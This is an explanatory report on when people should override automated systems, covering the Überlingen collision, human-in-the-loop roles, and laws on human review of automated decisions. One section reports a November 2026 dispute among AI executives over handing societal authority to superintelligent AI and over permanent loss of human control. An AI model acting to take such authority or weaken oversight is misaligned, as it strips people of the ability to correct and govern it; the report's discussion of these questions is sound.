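| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Nobody on either aircraft survived. Yet either source of instructions alone would have prevented the collision. The aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The controller's order came too late to maintain the required distance, but it would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not also instructed the Boeing to descend.

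The controller and the Tupolev's crew knew about his order, which TCAS could not receive. But only TCAS had the most important information, which was what the other crew had been told to do. Until 20 seconds before the collision, the controller's radar picture, which refreshed every 12 seconds, could not have shown him that the Boeing was descending. By then he had turned to a third aircraft, believing he had solved the problem. The Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing, but at night, with the two aircraft closing at about 700 knots, they could not judge its path by eye. Their navigator thought it would pass beneath them.

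They had 36 seconds to resolve the contradiction. A visual alert on the controller's screen would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, but maintenance work had disabled it. He was also covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested.

TCAS also had a weakness. It kept instructing the Boeing's crew to descend even though the Tupolev was descending too. The installed version could reverse its instructions, but only under conditions that this encounter did not meet. Engineers had already developed a modification that would have reversed the instructions, according to an analysis by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. If the Boeing's crew had then climbed, the aircraft would have missed each other.

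The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, told pilots that its TCAS procedures did not stop them from using their "best judgement". The Tupolev's manual described keeping a lookout and obeying controllers as the most important ways to avoid a collision, but it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted ICAO's ambiguous rules differently.

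Three months after the accident, BFU recommended requiring pilots to obey TCAS even if a controller told them to do the opposite. ICAO's procedures now require this. They allow an exception if following the TCAS instruction would endanger the aircraft, but even then the crew must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

### When each should prevail

The Tupolev's crew and Petrov both trusted something other than the automatic system, but their decisions carried different risks. If Petrov was wrong, ground radar would have detected the missiles some minutes later and his superiors could have changed their minds, whereas the Tupolev's crew had no later chance to discover a mistake. The case for letting a person overrule a machine is strongest when doing so postpones something irreversible and better evidence is coming.

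Waiting can be dangerous even then. Soviet commanders worried that a real attack might destroy their missiles before they could launch them, and an officer who dismissed a true warning would have left them even less time. But a mistaken retaliation would have been far worse than a delayed one. Chatham House, the British policy institute, includes the 1983 alarm among cases that show a reliance on people as gatekeepers against catastrophe. Requiring a person to agree first is useful when the danger lies in acting, but it only causes delay when the danger lies in failing to act, as it does when two aircraft are about to collide.

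It also matters whether anyone else is relying on the instruction. The Boeing's pilots descended on the assumption that the Tupolev would climb, or at least not descend. Suppose that each crew independently departs from TCAS in one encounter out of ten, for reasons that seem good at the time. At least one of the two crews will then depart from it in 19 per cent of encounters (1 − 0.9²), and the other crew won't know. A pilot's judgement would have to be much better than the system's to make up for that. BFU concluded that it is right in principle for pilots to have the final say, but that in this situation they have no better basis for a decision than TCAS.

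Pilots have less reason to obey TCAS if they have information it lacks, such as a warning of high ground below, and the current rule allows for that. A controller's instruction conveys only what one person on the ground wants the crew to do, based on an older, more slowly updated picture of the same two aircraft, so it doesn't give pilots the same reason to disobey TCAS.

Warsaw is harder to classify. The pilots had good reason to want the spoilers and no other aircraft was relying on the lock, which are grounds for letting them override it. But the lock has to work for every flight, including one on which a confused crew wrongly believes it has landed. The Warsaw pilots were themselves mistaken about the left leg, though they were right that the aircraft needed to slow down. An override that works only close to the ground, where a mistake does less harm, is easier to defend than one that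 works at any height.

When people have only seconds to act, somebody has to decide in advance which instruction takes priority. The Tupolev's co-pilot noticed the contradiction and mentioned it twice, but nobody in the cockpit said that TCAS took precedence. Bainbridge's advice that failures developing within seconds need an automatic response applies here too, because a crew that must first debate which instruction to follow loses much of the warning time.

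### Why famous cases mislead

Stories about emergencies are a poor guide to how often people or machines are right. Automatic systems that work correctly rarely make the news, and neither do people who needlessly override a machine without causing harm. An A320's lock may have stopped a pilot on some other flight from raising the spoilers too early, but if so, there was no accident to investigate.

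In another invented example, an automatic system gives 10,000 emergency warnings, of which 9,900 are right. People override 99 of the correct warnings and 50 of the 100 wrong ones. Most of these decisions have no dramatic consequences, but suppose that the following cases become famous:

| | All cases | Famous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warning, followed | 9,801 | 0 |
| Correct warning, overridden | 99 | 4 accidents |
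| Wrong warning, followed | 50 | 3 accidents |
| Wrong warning, overridden | 50 | 5 rescues |

The machine was wrong in eight of the 12 famous cases, but in only 1 per cent of all cases. People were right in five of the nine famous overrides, but in only about a third of all overrides. Someone who had read only the famous stories would greatly underrate the machine and overrate the people who overruled it, even though every story was accurate.

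Chance and secrecy affect which cases become famous. The public learned about Petrov only in the 1990s, through the memoirs of the retired Soviet general Yuri Votintsev. Other officers may have dismissed false alarms that nobody wrote about. In aviation, investigators publish reports on many near misses, but few people read them. In February 2005, another Tu-154 under Zurich's control came too close to an Airbus A319. The Swiss Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Final Report No. 1926* classes this as a serious incident, but the event is far less well known than the Überlingen collision.

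Retelling an accident can add a further bias. *Let the brain take the strain*, an article in the popular computing magazine cs4fn, uses the Warsaw accident to argue that people are better than computers at dealing with the unexpected. It says that the sensors never registered the touchdown, but they registered it after nine seconds. It also leaves out the tailwind and the pilots' decision to continue.

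A fair comparison would need a record of every warning and what people did about it, including the warnings that came to nothing. After the collision, investigators found one of these in the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. It was a traffic warning issued just after take-off from Moscow, less than three hours before the collision, and it lasted 16 seconds.

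## Is there a reason to keep a human decision-maker if the machine is more accurate?

Some reasons for wanting a person to decide have nothing to do with accuracy. Even if a city's bail formula were more accurate than any of its judges, a defendant might still want a judge, who can listen, give reasons and answer for the result.

People can keep control of each decision or of the system as a whole. An officer who checks a welfare debt before the notice goes out controls that decision, while ministers control the system if they choose what it is for and can correct it or switch it off. Some arguments for keeping one kind of control don't support keeping the other.

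### What the person is for

Lawmakers often require a human in the loop without specifying what the person should do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine possible roles:

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and adapt a general recommendation to an individual |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it fails |
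| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the people affected |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation |
| Friction | Slow the system down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

The corrective and resilience roles make sense only if the person improves the system's performance. Most of the other roles could justify keeping someone who makes it less accurate, some more convincingly than others. A stand-in may only tick a box. The warm-body role protects the reviewer's livelihood but may harm the patient or defendant. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals who want to protect their jobs can claim to be worried about errors that might be easier to reduce by improving the algorithm.

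The role also determines what the person needs. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision must understand how the machine reached it but doesn't need the power to change it, and someone who is there only to take the blame needs neither that understanding nor that power.

### Someone must answer for the decision

One reason to keep a human decision-maker is that a person, unlike a formula, can apologise, lose their job or go to prison. If no person makes the decision, there may be nobody to hold responsible for it, and officials may hand difficult decisions to a machine for that reason. Requiring a human decision-maker gives an injured person someone to blame or sue. But this argument fails if the decision-maker could not have prevented the harm, or if someone else could answer for it just as well.

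Crootof and colleagues think it may be fair to hold the human in the loop responsible if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Reviewers often lack at least one of these. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system's failure much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the technology and the people who designed, bought and installed it.

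Crootof and colleagues give the example of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with another vessel in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed several safeguards and let one station take over the steering from another without either helmsman realising. The screen showed which station was in control, but in very small type. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers, and nobody responsible for developing or installing the original is known to have faced any consequences.

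Boeing likewise first blamed the pilots when two of its 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators later found that the automated flight controls had a design flaw and that Boeing had misled the regulator about them, so the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information.

The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe is a less clear case. She could have prevented the death by watching the road, but Uber had given her a task that people do badly.

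An organisation can also answer for a system that has no human in the loop. Lifts, for example, don't need attendants just so that someone can be blamed for an accident. The Australian government has paid for Robodebt's errors but admitted no liability in the latest settlement, so an organisation can pay without anyone accepting responsibility. Accountability is therefore a good reason to name the people who answer for a system and could have changed it, but a much weaker reason to have a person review each decision.

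### Being heard by a person

Some European lawyers regard having a human decision-maker as a fundamental right. One of their arguments is that letting a machine make an important decision about someone treats them as an object, reduced to a "data shadow" of recorded facts. The strong form of this argument is that a human's presence in itself makes a decision more humane. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky dismisses this view as "neo-Luddite". It is also hard to see how a human clerk shows people more respect if all the clerk can do is tell them that the computer won't allow what they ask.

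A weaker form of the argument is easier to defend. It holds that people should be able to describe their situation in their own words and dispute what others have recorded about them, and that a human decision-maker makes this possible. This would no longer be a reason to keep a human if a machine could listen and respond equally well, and language models can already take in such an account. Having a human decision-maker also doesn't guarantee that people are heard, since the bail judges described earlier generally made up their minds before the hearing began.

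People seem to care who decides. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But their judgments depended far more on whether the data had been gathered for that decision or compiled by a third party. A decision that seems legitimate may still be bad, so adding a human decision-maker might only make people more willing to accept a bad decision.

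A less accurate human also does harm. In an invented example, a machine wrongly jails 30 of every 1,000 defendants and human judges wrongly jail 50. Keeping the judges gives 1,000 people a human decision but puts 20 more of them in jail by mistake. If V is the value to each defendant of having a human decide, C is the harm of being wrongly jailed, and the error rates are h for the judges and m for the machine, keeping the judges is worthwhile only if

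V > (h − m) × C.

Here h − m is 0.02, so a human decision must be worth at least a fiftieth of the harm of being wrongly jailed. Some defendants might value it that much. Fewer would if a mistake could lead to their death, because C would be far larger and V might be about the same.

Someone who believes that a human decision is a right may refuse to weigh that right against errors. They would then have to explain why the 20 people wrongly jailed don't have an equally strong claim to a more accurate decision. One compromise is for an official to hear the defendant and correct the record before the machine decides. This keeps the hearing and avoids the judge's extra errors, but it won't satisfy someone who wants the official to have the power to say yes.

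The strength of the case for keeping a human decision-maker depends on the decision. Crootof and colleagues point out that an incoming missile has no right to have a human decide whether to shoot it down. But they think there might be a case for a human judge in criminal sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately.

### Can people give their real reasons?

Anyone who wants to challenge a decision needs to know the reasons for it. Machine learning often makes those reasons hard to learn, because a model may be too complex for anyone to follow or may rely on a statistical pattern that people can identify but can't make sense of. Many legal scholars therefore want humans to make decisions that call for an explanation.

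In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) argues that human judges don't meet this standard either. (Hercules is the ideal judge imagined by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin.) Cox divides an explanation into a description of how the decision-maker reached the decision and a justification for accepting it. In an "aligned" explanation, the two match. If they don't, someone whose case has the same justifying facts may get a different result, and the losing side can't tell why. Cox's argument applies even to honest judges who know their own minds, so it goes beyond the usual doubts that people hide their motives or don't know them.

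The argument rests on normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do rather than about the facts. In Cox's example, a self-driving car is heading out of control towards a crowded junction. A bystander, Turner, hacks it and makes it turn, knowing that it will hit a cyclist, Primo, who then sues her. One view of the law is that Turner must pay because she used Primo as a mere means of saving others. Another is that public necessity is a complete defence. The judge finds the two views equally convincing.

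The judge has to rule for one side and write an opinion explaining why. But the reasons he gives can't have decided the case, since he found the opposing ones just as convincing. Something else did, and the opinion will leave it out. Cox argues that the judge would almost certainly defeat his own purpose by disclosing his doubt. On both views, deciding for the wrong reasons is a serious wrong, and "I could not choose" is presumably not a good reason.

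The example is deliberately extreme. Judges are rarely so evenly divided, and they can write that a case was close. Still, it shows that replacing a machine with a person doesn't guarantee an explanation that matches the decision.

People can challenge a decision even without such an explanation. An appeal court can check whether the stated reasons support the result, whatever was in the judge's mind, and it could do the same with the reasons given with a machine's decision. It matters more that the court can reverse the result and that its ruling affects similar cases. The tribunal rulings against Robodebt reversed individual debts but did not affect similar cases.

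Automation also concentrates power. If a formula replaces 62 bail judges, whoever sets its threshold affects every defendant, whereas one harsh judge affected only some of them. No judge is left who could refuse to apply a bad rule. But a single formula is easier to inspect than 62 judges, and correcting it corrects every future decision.

### Who decides what a better decision is?

A common reply to all these arguments is that people have a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Cox objects that this assumes we know what "better" means. A bail formula can estimate how likely a defendant is to commit a crime, but data on past defendants can't determine how much risk justifies keeping an unconvicted person in jail.

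It may seem that officials should simply choose the view they find most plausible and build it into the machine. Cox rejects this because it ignores what is at stake if they are wrong. Suppose that officials think there is a 60 per cent chance that jailing a certain group of defendants is justified and a 40 per cent chance that it is a grave injustice. If jailing them is justified, releasing them is a wrong of size 1. If it is unjust, jailing them is a wrong of size 10. The expected wrongs are:

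- jailing them: 0.4 × 10 = 4
- releasing them: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

The likelier view favours jail, but releasing them is much the safer choice morally. (The calculation assumes that the two wrongs can go on one scale, which philosophers dispute.)

An official who follows only the likelier view can also miss an option that is at least as good on every view and better on some. Suppose jail and a curfew at home are equally good on the likelier view, but the curfew is much better on the other. The curfew is then the obvious choice, but this official has no reason to choose it.

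This is an objection to machines with a single fixed aim. Cox acknowledges that engineers are working on systems that represent uncertainty about their aims and can answer "I don't know", and thinks machines may even help people with moral judgements. The argument therefore shows that pursuing a chosen aim more accurately doesn't make the aim right, but not that moral judgements are impossible to automate.

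For Cox, the important question is how many cases a choice should cover. People can settle their doubts once, in a rule for thousands of cases, or separately in each case or on each issue, and the results may conflict. Cox adapts a puzzle from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager to show this. Suppose that a claimant wins only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and that a judge gives equal weight to three approaches to the law:

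| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach A | Yes | Yes | Claimant |
| Approach B | Yes | No | Defendant |
| Approach C | No | Yes | Defendant |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Defendant |

If the judge settles each issue by majority, the claimant should win, because there was a contract and the defendant broke it. If the judge instead counts the final results, the defendant wins two to one.

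Cox has no general answer and thinks the best choice depends on the setting. There is no time to deliberate just before a car crash, and human drivers also use rules of thumb in that moment, so it makes sense to fix a self-driving car's rule in advance. The purpose of a court, though, may be to confront hard cases one at a time.

Where people agree on the aim, as they mostly do about detecting tumours, the argument gives little reason to prefer a less accurate human. Where they disagree, it clearly supports human control over the system's aims, but a legislature could exercise that control by revising a formula every year. The case for a human in each decision also depends on people discovering what is wrong with a rule by applying it. Robodebt is some evidence that they do, since tribunal members found the fault in averaging by examining individual debts, though checking a sample of cases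 might have been enough to reveal it.

### The public dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of rival AI companies argued about whether people should eventually hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The idea was already familiar in the industry. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone building AI at a large laboratory who did not want AI to rule humanity but could see no other outcome. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* (2026), he said people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

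In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November 2026), Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They think refusing to do so would be irrational, or even unethical, once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing disease. They compare the handover to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

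Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also said curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" would be "a terrible sales pitch". Without disputing that AI might decide better, Altman was arguing that people would still lose something by letting it decide.

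Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the Axios account the same day. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions do not justify giving up self-government. Axios stood by its report, which included Anthropic's statement that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

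Amodei thought the Axios report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task. He called the first a terrible idea. He had mixed views on the second, which includes driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as writing that more autonomy is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". But he accepted that some uses might have to slow down or stop to limit job losses, and that people might need to limit how far AI builds its own successors. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

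His earlier remarks only partly fit this distinction. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which fits if he meant tasks such as driving. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. But a 2024 essay described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps on the basis of human values. Distributing resources in this way is much closer to governing. The Straits Times notes that his reply did not address his previous remarks.

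Carrying out tasks can also become a way of governing. Robodebt's software had the task of calculating welfare debts, but each calculation also applied the policy that an annual average proves a debt. An AI that assessed every benefit claim, loan and bail application might have great power over society even if nobody had decided that it should govern.

The three executives disagreed less than the exchange suggests. All of them rejected a handover of society, and none called in these remarks for a person to approve every automated decision. They also compete to sell AI, and Anthropic had listed its shares only the week before, so their public statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do.

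People can control a system in name only, as a powerless clerk does a single case. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Elected governments could then still have the final say but be unable to tell whether the systems they oversee are working. In TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, Altman warns that a loss of control may be permanent, so keeping the ability to stop a system matters more than reviewing each thing it does.

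On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a control of this type. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each further step. No one would have to review individual decisions, but each company would have to keep to the limits even though it could gain by breaking them.

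## What does the law require of human review, and does it work?

The limits Altman and Brockman proposed would apply to whole AI systems, but most existing laws on automated decisions cover single decisions about individuals, such as a refused loan or a lost job. Some require a person to take part in the decision, while others let people ask for a human review afterwards.

| Law | When it applies | What the person must do | Start date |
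|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Software alone makes a significant decision about someone | Take part in the decision or, under some exceptions, review it on request | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | As above | Review the decision on request | 5 February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | An organisation uses a "high-risk" AI system | Oversee the system, with the power to override or stop it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
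| California Senate Bill 1120 | A health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary | Make the decision, as a qualified clinician | January 2025 |

### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

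Human review therefore has two legal roles, as the law firm Shoosmiths explains in *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London Councils. It helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it is also one of the safeguards an organisation may have to provide.

Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organisation might try to avoid it by employing someone just to click "approve". The European data protection authorities warn in their guidelines that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", as quoted in the Dutch authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). They call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

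Another way around the rule appears when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a loan applicant's score, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and maintained that the bank had made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to question, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA denied making any decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

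This ruling looks at how lenders behave, so a bank employee's formal power to ignore the score is not enough. The court did not say how often lenders must follow the score to count as drawing strongly on it. Loan officers who refuse 990 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores clearly do, but the answer is less obvious if they refuse 700, since they might have refused many of the same people without the score.

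### When is human involvement meaningful?

Uber drivers have tested this in Dutch courts, after the company closed their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, and a district court accepted that claim in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in the drivers' favour, because Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. If drivers had to prove that a review was only symbolic, they would have little chance of winning such a case, because they can't see what happens inside the company.

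In a later, simpler case against Uber, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 on 21 August 2026 over events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The investigation began after 171 French drivers complained.

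The authority found that nobody at Uber had assessed these cases before the drivers lost their income, so it did not have to decide how much review would have been enough. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine is about 46 per cent of the maximum. Uber has appealed. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, reports that the company calls the amount disproportionate and says people now take part in these decisions.

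The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Organisations there may now generally let software make significant decisions, provided they follow Article 22C. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, have a human intervene and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

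The new text, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". It doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case. A future government could use this power to accept a fairly light check.

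For now, the most detailed account of what human review requires is *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance published on 31 March 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO says reviewers should have the authority to change a decision, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take into account the data behind the result. They must review the decision before it takes effect, and do so for every person affected. Spot checks don't meet the standard because they leave some people's cases unchecked. Helping to design the system doesn't count either, because designers do that work long before anyone applies.

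Employers have often fallen short of this standard. The ICO spoke to 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026, and most believed their recruitment software only supported human decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager sees each candidate's answers and a score of red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score but reads mainly the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting those candidates.

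The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A single recruitment process can therefore include real human decisions about successful candidates and automated ones about those rejected. Showing that someone carefully reviewed the successful candidates doesn't show that anyone considered the rest.

Proper review uses up some of the time that the software saved. If a manager spends five minutes on each of 1,000 applications, the review takes about 83 hours, or more than two working weeks. An employer can avoid this review by letting the software decide and providing the Article 22C safeguards. The ICO accepts either choice.

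### Losing safeguards when a person takes part

Oddly, this choice may leave a candidate rejected after a mediocre human review with weaker protection than one who had no review at all. Article 22C gives candidates a right to human intervention if software alone rejects them, but not if a manager rejects them after a brief review that just counts as meaningful, even if the same score largely determined the result.

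*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) suggests that older English law could fill part of this gap for decisions by public authorities. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, an education secretary ordered a council to go ahead with a plan to abolish its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils for those schools in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could do so without them. The House of Lords held that decision-makers must take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer the question the law requires them to decide.

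Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should likewise have to find out whether the system is suitable and reliable. This duty would cover problems that can't be seen in any single file. A welfare officer might check every figure in a claim and still not know that the software works badly for people with irregular earnings.

The duty is not very demanding, though. A court will find a breach only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq cites, questions whether this test is strict enough for AI. The person affected would also have to learn that the authority had used AI, and go to court.

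*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for broader changes, including a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need enough time, and permission to act on their view.

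The committee's standard is sensible but hard to apply, because an organisation buys a risk score to influence its staff. Reviewers' independence probably depends on whether they also have their own evidence, as the Allegheny hotline staff did. The committee's recommendations are not law, and the government had two months to respond to them.

### The AI Act's power to override and stop

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit, education, welfare and policing. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse any output, and stop the system with a button or something similar. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with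 the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Two qualified people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system's output. The results of the Pakistani trial with doctors trained to use AI suggest that awareness alone is a weak protection.

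None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Stand-alone systems, such as one that ranks job applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI built into products must comply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

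Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that Article 14 and the GDPR's Article 22 treat human involvement too simply. They distinguish three arrangements, using the example of a driver and a route planner. In "trivial monitoring", the planner offers one route, which the driver can only accept or refuse. In "endpoint action", it offers several and the driver picks one. In "involved interaction", the driver and planner go back and forth to settle the time of travel, the stops and the type of road.

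The difference matters because a reviewer's power to stop a system doesn't always help the person affected. Stopping Uber's software from suspending a driver lets the driver keep working, but stopping a bank's software from refusing a loan leaves the applicant without one until somebody approves it. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety, but they also find that it makes responsibility for mistakes harder to assign, because the person and the machine shape the decision together over many steps.

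### California's clinicians and managers

California's Senate Bill 1120 is more specific about who must decide. A health insurer may not let software deny, delay or change a patient's care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or other health professional competent in the relevant field must make that decision, after considering the patient's clinical history and the requesting provider's recommendation. Insurers can still use software to approve care. The law therefore requires a person only where a mistake could leave a patient untreated, not where software might approve unnecessary treatment.

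Requiring a clinician to make the decision does not ensure that the clinician reads the file. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of its process. Senate Bill 1120 helps prevent such reviews by listing what the clinician must consider, but it sets no minimum review time.

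A newer California law requires less of the reviewer. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports that from July 2027 employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must first corroborate its output. SmarterArticles objects that this person may be checking the system's conclusion against its own numbers. A manager could corroborate the output by confirming that a warehouse worker's recorded rate was too low, without ever learning that the scanner was broken.

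Other American bills vary even more in the human role they call for. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* finds that some call for "oversight", some for "meaningful review" and others for a human as the "final" decision-maker. The bills often don't make clear whether a worker gets a human decision from the start or only on appeal.

### Green's case against oversight rules

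In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some preserve an official's discretion to depart from the output, and others require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches assume people can reliably notice and correct a machine's errors, when the evidence suggests they can't.

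His second objection is that these policies can make flawed systems acceptable. Officials who would never let a dubious formula decide alone may approve it because a person will review its decisions. The reviewer then fails to catch its errors, and having a reviewer makes it harder to argue that anyone was careless in adopting the formula.

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the case of Eric Loomis, a defendant who objected that a judge had used a commercial risk score in sentencing him, although the company kept its method secret. The court allowed judges to keep considering such scores, as long as they came with written warnings about their limitations and did not determine the sentence. It relied on judges to give the right weight to scores whose calculation they could not inspect.

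Green proposes moving the main check to before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all, and show evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public would then have to review and approve these justifications through a democratic process. A trial like the one in Colorado could support the agency's case, but a promise that staff will use their judgement would not be enough. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has made a related recommendation that systems posing a high risk to human rights should need approval before use, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

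Under the proposal, staff keep making decisions as before while the agency gathers evidence about the algorithm, and nobody requires them to prove that their own judgement works. Most of the bail judges in the American study would have failed such a test. Putting the whole burden of proof on the algorithm could therefore prolong a worse practice, unless the agency also had to measure how well its staff decide.

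### Can better rules make reviewers effective?

Defenders of oversight can reply that Green's evidence shows only that bad review fails, and that a law can require reviewers to have authority, time and training as well as to be present. Johann Laux makes a related argument in a 2024 article, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. In Crick's summary, Laux looks beyond the individual reviewer to the institution around them, whose competence, information and incentives determine whether oversight is more than a formality.

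This reply is partly persuasive. Part of the trouble in earlier examples came from arrangements an organisation could change, such as Allegheny County's rule on supervisors' approval or Uber's use of a single operator in each test car. A regulator could prohibit such arrangements without expecting people to become naturally more attentive.

But some conditions for effective oversight are hard to create by law. Chiodo and colleagues cite an analysis by Sterz and others, who hold that an overseer needs four things to be effective: an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. An employer can grant the power in writing and improve understanding through training. Self-control is harder to ensure when a reviewer has already approved hundreds of correct results that day. Lawmakers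 could limit the number of cases per reviewer, but neither Article 14 nor the ICO's draft criteria set such a limit.

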